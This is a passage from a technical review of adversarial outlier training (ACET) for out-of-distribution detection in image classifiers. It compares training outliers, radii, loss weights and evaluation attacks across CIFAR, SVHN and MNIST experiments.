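| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

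The CEDA network behaves much like the linear example. Its mean confidence on noise is 10.0%, the lowest possible value, but the attack raises it to 98.5%. The attack raises ACET's mean confidence to only 11.2%, and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images accepts 0.8% of the attacked noise images.

The benefit hardly extends to ordinary photographs. CIFAR-100 images become no easier to detect, and photographs of classrooms become slightly harder. House numbers become much easier to detect, but CEDA accounts for nearly all of that gain. Training on noise images probably does little to lower a network's confidence on photographs that share textures and shapes with its own classes.

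The same noise helped more when the network was trained on SVHN. AUROC on classrooms rose from 0.945 for the plain network to 0.984 for CEDA and 0.997 for ACET, and the share of classrooms accepted fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. Classrooms look much less like SVHN's house numbers than like CIFAR-10's photographs, which may make it easier for low confidence learned on noise to carry over to them.

Across all four collections, the test errors and the AUROC on attacked noise were as follows:

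| Training data | Error, plain | Error, CEDA | Error, ACET | AUROC, plain | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

ACET barely reduces accuracy here. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 0.43 percentage points lower, but that may well be chance, because two equally good networks could differ by about that much on a test set of 10,000 images.

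MNIST is the exception, since CEDA alone seems to resist the attack there and even does slightly better than ACET. That result may overstate CEDA's robustness, because Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that CEDA networks in particular look much more robust than they are unless the evaluation also includes adversarial images made for other networks.

The average confidence can also be low even when some attacks succeed completely. On CIFAR-100, Hein and colleagues observed that the attack either raised the confidence to 100% or didn't raise it at all. ACET's figures fit this pattern. If 0.3% of the attacked images reach full confidence and the rest stay at the minimum of 1%, the mean is 1.3%, which is the value in the paper. When an attack makes no progress, the region may be truly safe, or there may have been no gradient for the attack to follow.

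### Attacked versions of normal images

ACET never trains on attacked normal images, but it makes some of them easier to detect. Hein and colleagues altered test images with PGD, within a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets, and tested whether the altered images could be detected by their low confidence. ACET raised the AUROC over the plain network from 0.36 to 0.69 on MNIST, from 0.004 to 0.78 on SVHN, from 0.03 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.27 on CIFAR-100.

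They found this somewhat unexpected, because adversarial images lie close to normal ones and the training lowers confidence only around noise. The training is a weak defence, since an AUROC of 0.51 is about the same as guessing and the CIFAR-100 network still accepts 97.5% of the attacked images at the usual threshold.

Augustin and colleagues measured a related effect on classification, using ACET networks trained with photographs as outliers, which were perturbed within an ℓ2 ball. On CIFAR-10, the ACET network still classified 52.3% of normal images correctly under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5. The plain network got none right, and a network trained on attacked normal images got 70.4%. They explain that ACET training stops irrelevant features from changing the confidence on outliers, and that this partly carries over to normal images. The effect varies a lot between datasets. The ACET network's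 accuracy under attack was 28.8% on SVHN and 6.2% on a subset of ImageNet, where the attack had a radius of 3.5.

ACET still leaves networks vulnerable to attacks that get normal images rejected, as Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO*.

### How the loss differs from Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure came out at about the same time as CEDA and has nearly the same objective. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also add a weighted outlier term to the ordinary loss, but theirs is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities:

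$$L_{OE}(f, z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z)$$

This loss is also lowest when all classes are equally probable. The average of the logarithms of the class probabilities is never greater than the logarithm of their average, $1/K$, so $L_{OE}$ is at least $\log K$, and it equals $\log K$ only if all the probabilities are the same.

The two losses differ away from the minimum, because $L_{out}$ depends only on the largest probability and $L_{OE}$ depends on all of them. The gradient with respect to the logit of the most probable class is $1 - p_k$ for $L_{out}$ and $p_k - 1/K$ for $L_{OE}$. For an outlier at a confidence of 0.999 with ten classes, these are 0.001 and 0.899. $L_{out}$ therefore gives the weakest correction where the network is most overconfident, and attacked outliers are usually in that state early in training. This is probably one reason Augustin and colleagues found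 the log confidence, $L_{out}$, harder to optimize. They used the cross-entropy version, $L_{OE}$, but still called the method ACET, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues also write the ACET objective with $L_{OE}$. Bitterwolf and colleagues also got better results after switching from $L_{out}$ to $L_{OE}$.

Without an attack, the choice of loss makes little difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the CEDA and Outlier Exposure losses on the same large collection of photographs. With outliers from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 91.8% for CEDA and 92.4% for Outlier Exposure, and with outliers from SVHN it was 97.9% and 97.6%. Neither network was robust to an adversary that could change each pixel by up to 0.01, but CEDA did better, with 31.9% against 11.0% for CIFAR-100 and 25.7% against 3.7% for SVHN.

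The original papers differ more in the outliers they train on than in their losses. Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs from the web and trained an existing network for only ten more epochs, with $\lambda = 0.5$. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over their test outliers, from 89.3% to 97.8%. They also tried training on images distorted with noise, but the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

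## Choosing the training outliers and the radius

ACET lowers confidence only around the outliers it trains on, so its protection depends on where those outliers come from and how far the training attack may move them. The network tends to learn more from outliers that resemble normal images, but a large radius around such an outlier can include images that the network should recognize.

### Noise or photographs

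The blurred noise of the original experiments costs nothing, but it hardly helped CIFAR-10 networks to reject ordinary photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argued that the training outliers should cover nearly any image the classifier could encounter. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web, and found that it worked much better than noise for ACET. They used 50 million of the pictures, so the network typically saw each outlier only once.

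With these outliers, ACET's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.7% for unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 98.3% for unaltered images of classrooms, compared with 85.2% and 85.8% for the original noise-trained network. The two experiments used different architectures, but their plain networks differed by less than two points on the same tests, so the outliers probably account for most of the gain. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01, ACET's AUROC was still 74.5% and 91.2%, while the plain network's was below 14% on both.

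Training on photographs also gives some protection against noise. At the same radius, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 98.8% on attacked blurred noise, which it was not trained on. The SVHN network had an AUROC of only 83.5% on this noise at a radius of 0.03, compared with at least 99.3% on every set of attacked photographs. Mixing some noise into the training outliers may therefore be worthwhile.

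In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) changed only the training outliers in two detectors that also attack their outliers during training, ALOE and ATD. They replaced the usual photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with house numbers, digits or Gaussian noise. The CIFAR-10 detectors became worse at rejecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack. They conclude that training outliers should be diverse and close to the normal images, but still clearly different from the normal classes.

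They support this with a simple model, in which the detector draws a straight boundary halfway between the normal inputs and the training outliers. Suppose each input is a single number, and each group of inputs has a standard deviation of 1. Normal inputs centre on 0 and test outliers on 4, and the adversary can move an outlier by 0.5. If the training outliers also centre on 4, the boundary is at 2, and 6.7% of the attacked outliers fall on the normal side. Centring the training outliers on 8 instead moves the boundary to 4 and raises that share to 69%.

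Detectors usually set the threshold from normal inputs, which would avoid that failure. The model provides a stronger reason to use diverse training outliers. If they all lie in one direction, outliers on the opposite side look even more normal than the normal inputs, and moving the threshold doesn't help. Spreading the training outliers all the way around the normal data solves this.

### Tiny Images or ImageNet-RC

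Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, trained ACET on Tiny Images and on an alternative they call ImageNet-RC. They made ImageNet-RC by cutting a random 32-by-32 piece from each ImageNet picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, but Chen, Li and colleagues expect the cropped pieces to rarely contain the labeled object. That may be optimistic for close-ups, since a dog can still fill most of a crop that covers a quarter of the picture.

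The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted (FPR at 95% TPR), averaged over six outlier collections. The attack used 40 PGD steps within the training radius of 8/255.

| Normal data | Unaltered, Tiny Images | Unaltered, ImageNet-RC | Attacked, Tiny Images | Attacked, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.31 | 29.33 | 2.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.28 | 10.72 | 74.45 | 17.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.93 | 19.79 | 76.27 | 26.23 |

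Chen and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings for both outlier sets, so the comparison is fair, and ImageNet-RC is better on all three datasets. The exact figures are less certain, because they trained each network only once and the results depend heavily on the architecture. With Tiny Images and a different architecture, WideResNet, ACET accepted 40.22% of attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 but 95.66% on CIFAR-100. A stronger attack on the Tiny Images networks raised the CIFAR-100 figure from 76.27% to 87.13%. They report no such test for ImageNet-RC, so the 17.10% may be somewhat optimistic.

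One likely reason for the difference is that Tiny Images contains more pictures of the CIFAR classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet-RC also helped on SVHN, and Chen and colleagues treat Tiny Images and SVHN as disjoint.

The training outliers that work best against unaltered test outliers don't always work best under attack. A CIFAR-10 model trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 3.66% of unaltered outliers when its training outliers came from Tiny Images and 9.70% when they came from ImageNet-RC, but under attack ImageNet-RC was slightly better. A developer who wants robustness should therefore compare candidate training sets under attack.

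### Contamination

An outlier set is contaminated if it contains pictures of the normal classes. Tiny Images is a clear case, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of it. Both teams removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of the same classes remain, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found some in their training batches.

The effect on confidence is easy to calculate for an unattacked outlier and the cross-entropy version of the outlier loss, $L_{OE}$. Suppose a certain kind of dog picture appears with density $p_{in}$ among the normal images and $p_{out}$ among the outliers. With $K$ classes, the best compromise between the two losses is

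$$p_{dog} = (1 - c) + \frac{c}{K}, \qquad c = \frac{\lambda\, p_{out}}{p_{in} + \lambda\, p_{out}}.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the confidence on dog pictures is 0.92 if they are a tenth as dense among the outliers as among the normal images, and it falls to 0.55 if they are equally dense in both. Deduplication doesn't prevent this drop, because the network generalizes from one dog picture to others.

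The attack probably makes contamination worse, because it can turn a blurry dog among the outliers into a more convincing dog, which the network then also learns to be unsure about.

The mean confidence on normal test images, in per cent, fits this account. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the Outlier Exposure and ACET networks on Tiny Images:

| Normal data | Plain | Outlier Exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
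| MNIST | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | 97.7 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 71.8 |

Confidence fell most on CIFAR-10, whose classes also appear among the outliers. The original noise-trained ACET network had a mean confidence of 94.8% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as its plain counterpart's. Detection can still work when confidence on normal images falls if confidence on outliers falls further, as it did here, but the drop makes normal images and outliers harder to separate.

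If the outlier source has class labels, a developer can drop the overlapping classes before training. Otherwise, the developer can inspect the outliers that get the highest confidence or use one of the later methods that select outliers during training.

### Replacements for Tiny Images

Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory category names, and its creators asked researchers to delete their copies. New projects therefore need another source of outliers, and results that used Tiny Images are hard to reproduce.

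Subsets of ImageNet are one replacement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) used one called TIN-597 for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10. This improved detection on most benchmarks but not on MNIST, probably because digits look so unlike the photographs in the outlier set. The network also became worse at classifying normal objects under changed conditions. This decline is easy to miss when all the normal test images resemble the training images.

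The test outliers should come from a different source than the training outliers, or the results will look too good. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a benchmark for time series, splits its outlier datasets into two groups and never uses the same group for both training and testing.

Many applications have no suitable collection of natural outliers, but outliers can be generated instead. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the main difficulty as making them diverse and representative while keeping them distinct from the normal data. Mirzaei and colleagues look up words related to the names of the normal classes, such as "nail" for "screw", and add negative descriptions such as "broken screw". An image generator then alters normal images until they match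 those words, and a filter discards results that still look normal.

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, combine generated outliers with an attack much like ACET's. They sampled about 10,000 images from BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the normal data, and doubled the variance of its random input to get less realistic pictures. Their attack takes a single step that lowers the *energy*

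$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)},$$

which tends to be low for normal inputs because their logits are large. With a step size of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.5$, they trained existing networks for ten more epochs. They don't give the pixel scale, so the 0.5 isn't directly comparable with the other radii here. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in per cent, with the energy as the detection score and an average over eight sets of unaltered outliers.

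| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 81.8 |
| Generated outliers | 94.5 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 84.4 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 94.5 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 91.1 |
| Generated outliers with attack | 94.4 | 96.8 | 74.8 | 93.7 |

Random noise accounts for 2.8 of the 3.0 points of improvement over plain generated outliers on CIFAR-10, and 6.7 of the 9.3 points on CIFAR-100. The attack itself adds a clear benefit only on CIFAR-100. Even a small number of outliers gave reasonable results, and adding more helped only up to a point.

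Training with PGD gave worse detection than training with a single-step attack. But Botschen and colleagues tested robustness only against another single-step attack, so their results don't show that single-step training is enough for robustness. An iterative attack might degrade detection far more.

### How large the ball can be

If a training outlier is a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, a ball of radius 0.3 around it contains every image with pixel values between 0.2 and 0.8. That includes any photograph of an aeroplane at 60% of its full contrast, so training on this ball would train the network to give low confidence on clearly visible aeroplanes. At a radius of 8/255, the aeroplane would have about 6% of its contrast, and at 0.01 it would have only 2%, which is too faint to see.

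With noise as outliers, even a radius of 0.3 is safe, because the adversary is very unlikely to be able to turn the noise into a given photograph. If each of the photograph's 3,072 values independently had a 90% chance of being within reach, the chance of reaching all of them would be about $10^{-141}$. Blurring the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar and raises this chance, but it should remain negligible.

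With photographs as outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. MNIST's white digits on black differ so much from photographs that even a large ball around a photograph is unlikely to contain one, but CIFAR-10 images look much like the outliers. The 0.01 radius isn't a known limit for ACET, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their settings so that a different method, which gives provable guarantees, would train stably, and used the same radii for ACET to keep the comparison fair. Chen and colleagues trained ACET on CIFAR-10 with a radius about three times as large.

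A larger radius seems to reduce accuracy. With a radius of 0.01, ACET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points lower than the plain network's (89.3% against 90.1%). With a radius of 8/255, Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 2.9 points (91.5% against 94.4%). The two experiments used different architectures, so the radius may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

Detection of unaltered outliers can also get worse. In the 8/255 experiments with Tiny Images, ACET accepted 12.28% of unaltered outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.66% for Outlier Exposure. With the WideResNet, the figures were 3.19% and 3.03%, so some architectures show almost no loss at the same radius.

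The application's threat model should determine the target radius, because training successfully at a smaller radius is of little use against an adversary who can make larger changes. If training fails at the target radius, using outliers farther from the normal classes may leave more room for the perturbations.

### How λ trades the two losses

The weight λ matters most where the two losses conflict. If no ball around an outlier reaches a normal image and the network is flexible enough, it can minimize both losses at once for any positive λ. With contaminated outliers, λ determines how much confidence the normal images lose. In the dog example with a density ratio of one tenth, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers the best confidence from 0.92 to 0.70.

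Chen and colleagues varied λ for their own method, ATOM, which trains on selected outliers and assigns them to an extra class. These are the shares of outliers accepted on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| λ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.25 | 51.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 37.41 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 20.55 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 14.01 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 19.57 |

Too small a weight harms detection far more under attack than on unaltered outliers. From 1 upwards, the differences are small and could be chance, since each row comes from a single run. ACET may be more sensitive to large values because its outlier loss directly penalizes confidence in the normal classes. A weight of 1 is a reasonable starting point, though Bitterwolf and colleagues had to reduce it to 0.3 for their provable method on MNIST because a higher value made training unstable at the large radius.

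### Recognizing a bad choice in validation

Validation needs normal images held out of training, held-out outliers from the training source, and outliers from at least one other source not used in the final test. The other source is needed because results on the training source can overstate how well the detector rejects outliers from elsewhere. ATOM accepted 5.42% of attacked outliers from held-out Tiny Images, but 20.55% of those from the six test collections.

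| Problem | What validation shows |
|---|---|
| Outliers too unlike those in use | High AUROC on the training source, little gain over a plain network on other sources |
| Contamination | Lower confidence on normal images even without an attack in training; the most confident outliers show normal classes |
| Radius too large | Confidence or accuracy on normal images falls as the radius grows, while the outliers stay the same |
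| λ too small | Good AUROC on unaltered outliers, poor AUROC under attack |
| λ too large | Low confidence on every input, and in the extreme case an AUROC near 0.5 |

A contaminated outlier set and too large a radius both lower confidence on normal images. To tell them apart, a developer can train a second network on the same outliers with the radius set to zero. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, confidence falls by 10 points with unattacked outliers and by another 13 with the attack. The first drop points to the outlier set, and reducing the radius won't fix it. The second could come from the radius or from the attack amplifying the contamination, so it makes sense to clean the outlier set before reducing the radius.

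## Testing the detector inside the ball it was trained on

The first attack test should use the same norm and radius as training, because a detector that fails there has little chance against a wider threat model. Since PGD can miss the worst point in the ball, the test attack should be much stronger than the training attack.

### Attacking the score instead of the classifier

Standard attack software looks for an image that the classifier mislabels. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, distinguish this from an attack that fools the detector. They tested 16 detectors on normal images altered by attacks on the classifier. One of these attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the border between two classes. On CIFAR-10 it changed the label every time, but plain confidence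 still separated the attacked images from unmodified ones with an AUROC of 86.9%. Two classes are equally probable at the border, so the confidence there can't exceed 0.5, and an image just past it is easy to reject.

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of normal images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Lorenz and colleagues found that it detected PGD attacks on the classifier with an AUROC of 84.5%. When Chen and colleagues attacked outliers using the detector's own score, its AUROC at the same radius was 12.5%. The two studies used different networks and attacked different inputs, but the gap is large enough that the first figure is weak evidence of the detector's robustness.

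Recent papers still rely on weaker tests for their main results. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from a fixed classifier and reports AUROCs of 62% to 72% on four ImageNet networks, averaged over ten attacks on the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard say that the detector isn't robust to an adversary who targets it directly. Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of each input and combines the median score with a measure of the spread. Applied to plain confidence on CIFAR-10, ROSS raises the AUROC under the score-raising attack at 8/255 from 3.8% to 52.7%. But the attack follows the gradient of the original score, not the score that ROSS computes from the noisy copies, so 52.7% may be too high.

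The natural target for an attack on an ACET detector is the log confidence, $L_{out}$, which always ranks images as the detector does. Chen and colleagues instead maximized the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, $L_{OE}$, which usually rises with the log confidence but not always. With ten classes, if one has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, $L_{OE}$ is 4.15. If nine have a probability of about 0.111 and the tenth has $10^{-10}$, $L_{OE}$ is 4.28, although the confidence is only 0.111. An attack that maximizes $L_{OE}$ would therefore favor the second image, which the detector would almost certainly reject.

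### When the gradient vanishes

PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it stops if all the gradients are zero. This is called *gradient masking* when it hides a weakness the attack would otherwise find. In a ReLU network, the gradients can all be zero when every unit in some layer is off. The later layers then receive the same values for every image that keeps those units off, so the confidence is constant across those images.

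For example, let $m$ be the average brightness of an image, and let a network have a single hidden unit $h = \max\{0, 50(m - 0.6)\}$ and the logits $h$ and 0. A uniformly grey outlier with $m = 0.4$ gets the minimum confidence of 0.5. The unit is off, so PGD never moves the image, no matter how many steps it takes. But an adversary with a radius of 0.3 can brighten every pixel by 0.3, which raises $m$ to 0.7, $h$ to 5 and the confidence to 0.993.

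Random restarts don't solve this. If each of 3,072 values changes independently by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, their average typically moves by only about 0.003, but the unit switches on only if the average rises by more than 0.2.

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that zero gradients are a bigger problem for outliers than for normal images. A network that classifies well is unlikely to be completely flat around normal images, but it can easily be flat around outliers. ACET aims for this flatness, so a zero gradient isn't evidence of a fault. But when the gradient is exactly zero at the start of an attack on an outlier, the attack's failure is very weak evidence of robustness, so an evaluator should count how many outliers this affects.

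### A stronger search

Bitterwolf and colleagues designed their evaluation around this problem. It had the following parts:

1. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for 500 steps from each of five random starts. The target was the confidence, and every image had to stay within both the ball and the valid pixel range.
2. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, random starts from the whole ball often landed in flat regions for networks trained with their own provable method. They therefore started within 0.01 of the original image.
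3. They also tried a high-contrast start on MNIST. Pixels above 0.7 became 1, and all others became darker by 0.3, or black if they were already below 0.3. These images were more likely to have usable gradients.
4. From there they ran 200 steps of a more cautious PGD. If a step failed to raise the confidence, the attack undid it and halved the step size. After a successful step, the step size grew by 10%. This keeps the search from jumping into a flat region and staying there.
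5. They took the best adversarial images found for all the other networks and used them as further starting points. This is a *transfer attack*.
6. For each outlier, they kept the highest confidence that any of the attacks had reached.

Leaving out the transfer attack makes CEDA look much more robust than it is, but the effect is smaller for Outlier Exposure. This surprised Bitterwolf and colleagues because the two training objectives are so similar. The cause may be that CEDA networks are flat around many outliers but still have high-confidence regions nearby, which an attack can reach by following another network's gradients. Comparing CEDA with ACET using PGD alone could therefore understate the benefit of the attack in ACET's training.

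The last step matters because different attacks often succeed on different images. Suppose one attack raises the detector's confidence on half of the outliers above its confidence on every normal image and leaves the rest below, and a second attack does the same to the other half. Each attack alone gives an AUROC of 50%. An adversary who tries both and keeps the better result for each outlier reduces it to 0%.

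Such a search, with 500 steps from each of five starts, takes 2,500 gradient computations per image. For 1,000 outliers that is 2.5 million, about as many as 50 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore attacked only 1,000 images from each collection. With that sample size, an AUROC of 75% has a standard error of up to about 1.4 percentage points from the random selection of images.

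### Ties in the AUROC

The *adversarial AUROC* is the AUROC calculated from these worst-case confidences. The usual formula counts a tie between a normal image and an outlier as half a correct ordering. If an attack drives an outlier's confidence so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and many normal images also round to 1, the detector gets half credit for pairs it can't separate. In single precision with two classes, this rounding happens once the logits are about 17 apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a conservative AUROC that gives no credit for ties, although it made no difference to their published figures.

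Giving no credit for ties would make a large difference for ROWL, the "background"-class method of Sehwag and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ROWL gives each input a score of 0 or 1, so almost every comparison under attack is a tie. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 49.5%, compared with 0.3% for Outlier Exposure, but both methods accepted more than 99.9% of the attacked outliers. Without credit for ties, ROWL's AUROC would be about 0.02%.

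### ACET against Outlier Exposure

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The score before the slash is for unaltered outliers, and the score after it is for attacked outliers. Training and testing both used a radius of 0.01.

| Outliers | Plain | CEDA | Outlier Exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 / 13.0 | 91.8 / 31.9 | 92.4 / 11.0 | 90.7 / 74.5 |
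| SVHN | 87.7 / 10.6 | 97.9 / 25.7 | 97.6 / 3.7 | 96.6 / 88.0 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 88.9 / 13.6 | 98.9 / 53.9 | 98.9 / 20.0 | 98.3 / 91.2 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 83.5 / 15.5 | 90.1 / 32.6 | 90.3 / 12.1 | 89.5 / 74.7 |
| Uniform noise | 90.8 / 56.4 | 97.3 / 70.5 | 98.7 / 75.7 | 99.7 / 98.9 |

ACET is at most 1.7 points worse than Outlier Exposure on unaltered photographs, and under attack it is more than 60 points better on every collection. Outlier Exposure considerably improves detection of unaltered outliers, but under attack it does even worse than ordinary training on three of the four photograph collections. Good results on unaltered outliers are therefore not evidence of robustness, even at this small radius.

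Part of CEDA's lead over Outlier Exposure on attacked photographs may come from attacks that still failed to find the worst point. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of their adversarial AUROCs may be too high. ACET's may be too, since the provable bounds they computed couldn't rule out an AUROC of 0 for any ACET network.

For the SVHN networks at a radius of 0.03, ACET had an AUROC of 99.4% on attacked CIFAR-100 images, compared with 60.2% for Outlier Exposure. Uniform noise was an exception, with ACET at 96.3%, below Outlier Exposure at 98.2% and CEDA at 99.3%.

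The weakest ACET result came from a network trained on MNIST digits and tested on handwritten letters attacked within a radius of 0.3. The AUROC fell from 95.9% on unaltered letters to 61.5% on attacked ones. On pictures of clothing, the same network reached 98.4% under attack.

Letters are made of the same kinds of strokes as digits, and the training outliers were photographs, so the network had learned little about letters. Its mean confidence on unaltered letters was already 75.0%, compared with 12.3% on clothing. The mean on real digits was 99.6%, so most letters still ranked below most digits, which explains the good AUROC without an attack. The adversary only had to close the small gap between letters and digits. Some letters, such as "l" and "o", can look exactly like digits, so a perfect score isn't possible. Outlier Exposure did even worse, with 50.9% under attack.

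### Why another test gave worse results

Chen and colleagues also tested ACET on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 78.05% under attack, with 74.45% of the attacked outliers accepted at the usual threshold. Both groups trained on Tiny Images, but most of the other settings differed:

| Setting | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in training and testing | 0.01 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
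| Attack in training | 40 steps on every outlier | 5 steps on half of the outliers |
| Attack in testing | Auto-PGD, 500 steps, 5 starts, plus transfer | PGD, 40 steps, random start |
| Target of the test attack | Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform |
| Network | Simple convolutional network | DenseNet |
| Results | AUROC for each outlier collection | Mean AUROC and FPR over six collections |

SVHN is the only outlier dataset used in both papers' main CIFAR-10 tests. ACET's AUROC on attacked SVHN images was 88.0% for Bitterwolf and colleagues and 69.4% for Chen and colleagues. The difference in attack radius alone could explain this gap. When Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked their network at 0.03, three times its training radius, its AUROC on SVHN fell to 49.1%. Chen and colleagues' network did better at about the same radius, as expected of a network trained for that radius, but it also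 faced a weaker attack.

The difference in test attacks works in the opposite direction, since the lower result came from the weaker attack. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with 100 steps and five restarts, for ACET and for their own method, ATOM. All figures are in per cent:

| Normal data | Method | AUROC, 40 steps | AUROC, stronger attack | FPR, 40 steps | FPR, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
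| SVHN | ACET | 86.75 | 83.89 | 29.33 | 33.64 |
| SVHN | ATOM | 98.00 | 97.37 | 7.02 | 8.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 78.05 | 76.29 | 74.45 | 76.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 88.94 | 83.78 | 20.55 | 26.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 59.45 | 48.77 | 76.27 | 87.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 88.03 | 82.32 | 38.72 | 45.11 |

The stronger attack lowers ACET's AUROC by less than two points on CIFAR-10 but by almost eleven on CIFAR-100. Forty steps were clearly too few on CIFAR-100, and 100 may also be too few, because every figure still fell under the stronger attack. ATOM remains ahead on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 10.9 to 7.5 points.

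ACET's robustness also depends on the architecture. Under the 40-step attack, replacing the DenseNet with a WideResNet raised ACET's AUROC from 78.05% to 89.52% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 59.45% to 41.38% on CIFAR-100. The weaker attack that Chen and colleagues used in training could also have made ACET less robust, but they didn't test its effect separately.

The choice of test outliers has a similarly large effect. For the same DenseNet, the AUROC under attack ranged from 66.8% on Places365, a collection of scenes, to 90.6% on cropped LSUN images. An average over six collections can differ a lot from the result on any one of them.

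The two metrics give quite different impressions of the same experiment. An FPR of 74.45% at 95% TPR is compatible with any AUROC from about 24% to 96%, because it doesn't measure how far above the threshold the accepted outliers are. The share of normal images with higher confidence than these outliers could be anywhere from about 95%, if the outliers all lie just above the threshold, to zero, if they lie above every normal image.

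On shrunken LSUN images, the two metrics favor different methods. Under attack, ACET had the better AUROC, at 84.0% against 71.8% for ATOM. But ATOM accepted fewer outliers at the threshold tested, 52.8% against 70.5%, which makes it the safer detector there. These figures imply that the average outlier ACET accepted looked more normal than only about a fifth of the real normal images, compared with about half for ATOM. Raising the threshold would therefore help ACET more, but would also reject more normal images.

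## Stating a wider threat model and testing larger changes

An adversary can make changes outside the perturbation ball used in training. Brightening a picture, rotating it or replacing it with a different one may work just as well. Before testing a detector against such changes, an evaluator has to state exactly which ones the adversary is allowed to make.

### From a ball to any set of images

Let $\Omega(x)$ be the set of all images that the adversary may make from an outlier $x$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test outliers, and let $G(x) = 1$ mean that the detector accepts $x$. The worst-case false positive rate, in a slightly more general form of the definition used by Chen and colleagues, is

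$$\mathrm{FPR}(G; Q, \Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\max_{x' \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}[G(x') = 1]\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An outlier therefore counts as accepted if the detector accepts at least one image in its set. The worst-case AUROC uses the highest confidence in $\Omega(x)$ for each outlier. If $\Omega(x)$ is the training ball, this is the ordinary robustness test. A generalised threat model uses a set that allows more changes.

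The main families are listed below. The limits for geometric and colour changes come from Yoon, Choi and colleagues, and the limits for corruptions and combinations come from Chen and colleagues.

| Family | Example of the allowed set |
|---|---|
| Larger radius | ℓ∞ ball of 0.03 for a network trained at 0.01 |
| Another norm | ℓ2 ball, or an ellipsoid shaped by the data |
| Corruptions | 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion at five strengths, so 75 versions of each image |
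| Combinations | A corruption followed by an ℓ∞ attack |
| Geometric changes | Rotation by up to 45°, shifts of up to 10 pixels, scaling by 0.9 to 1.5, shear of up to 30° |
| Colour changes | Brightness and contrast multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5, saturation by 0 to 2, any shift of hue |
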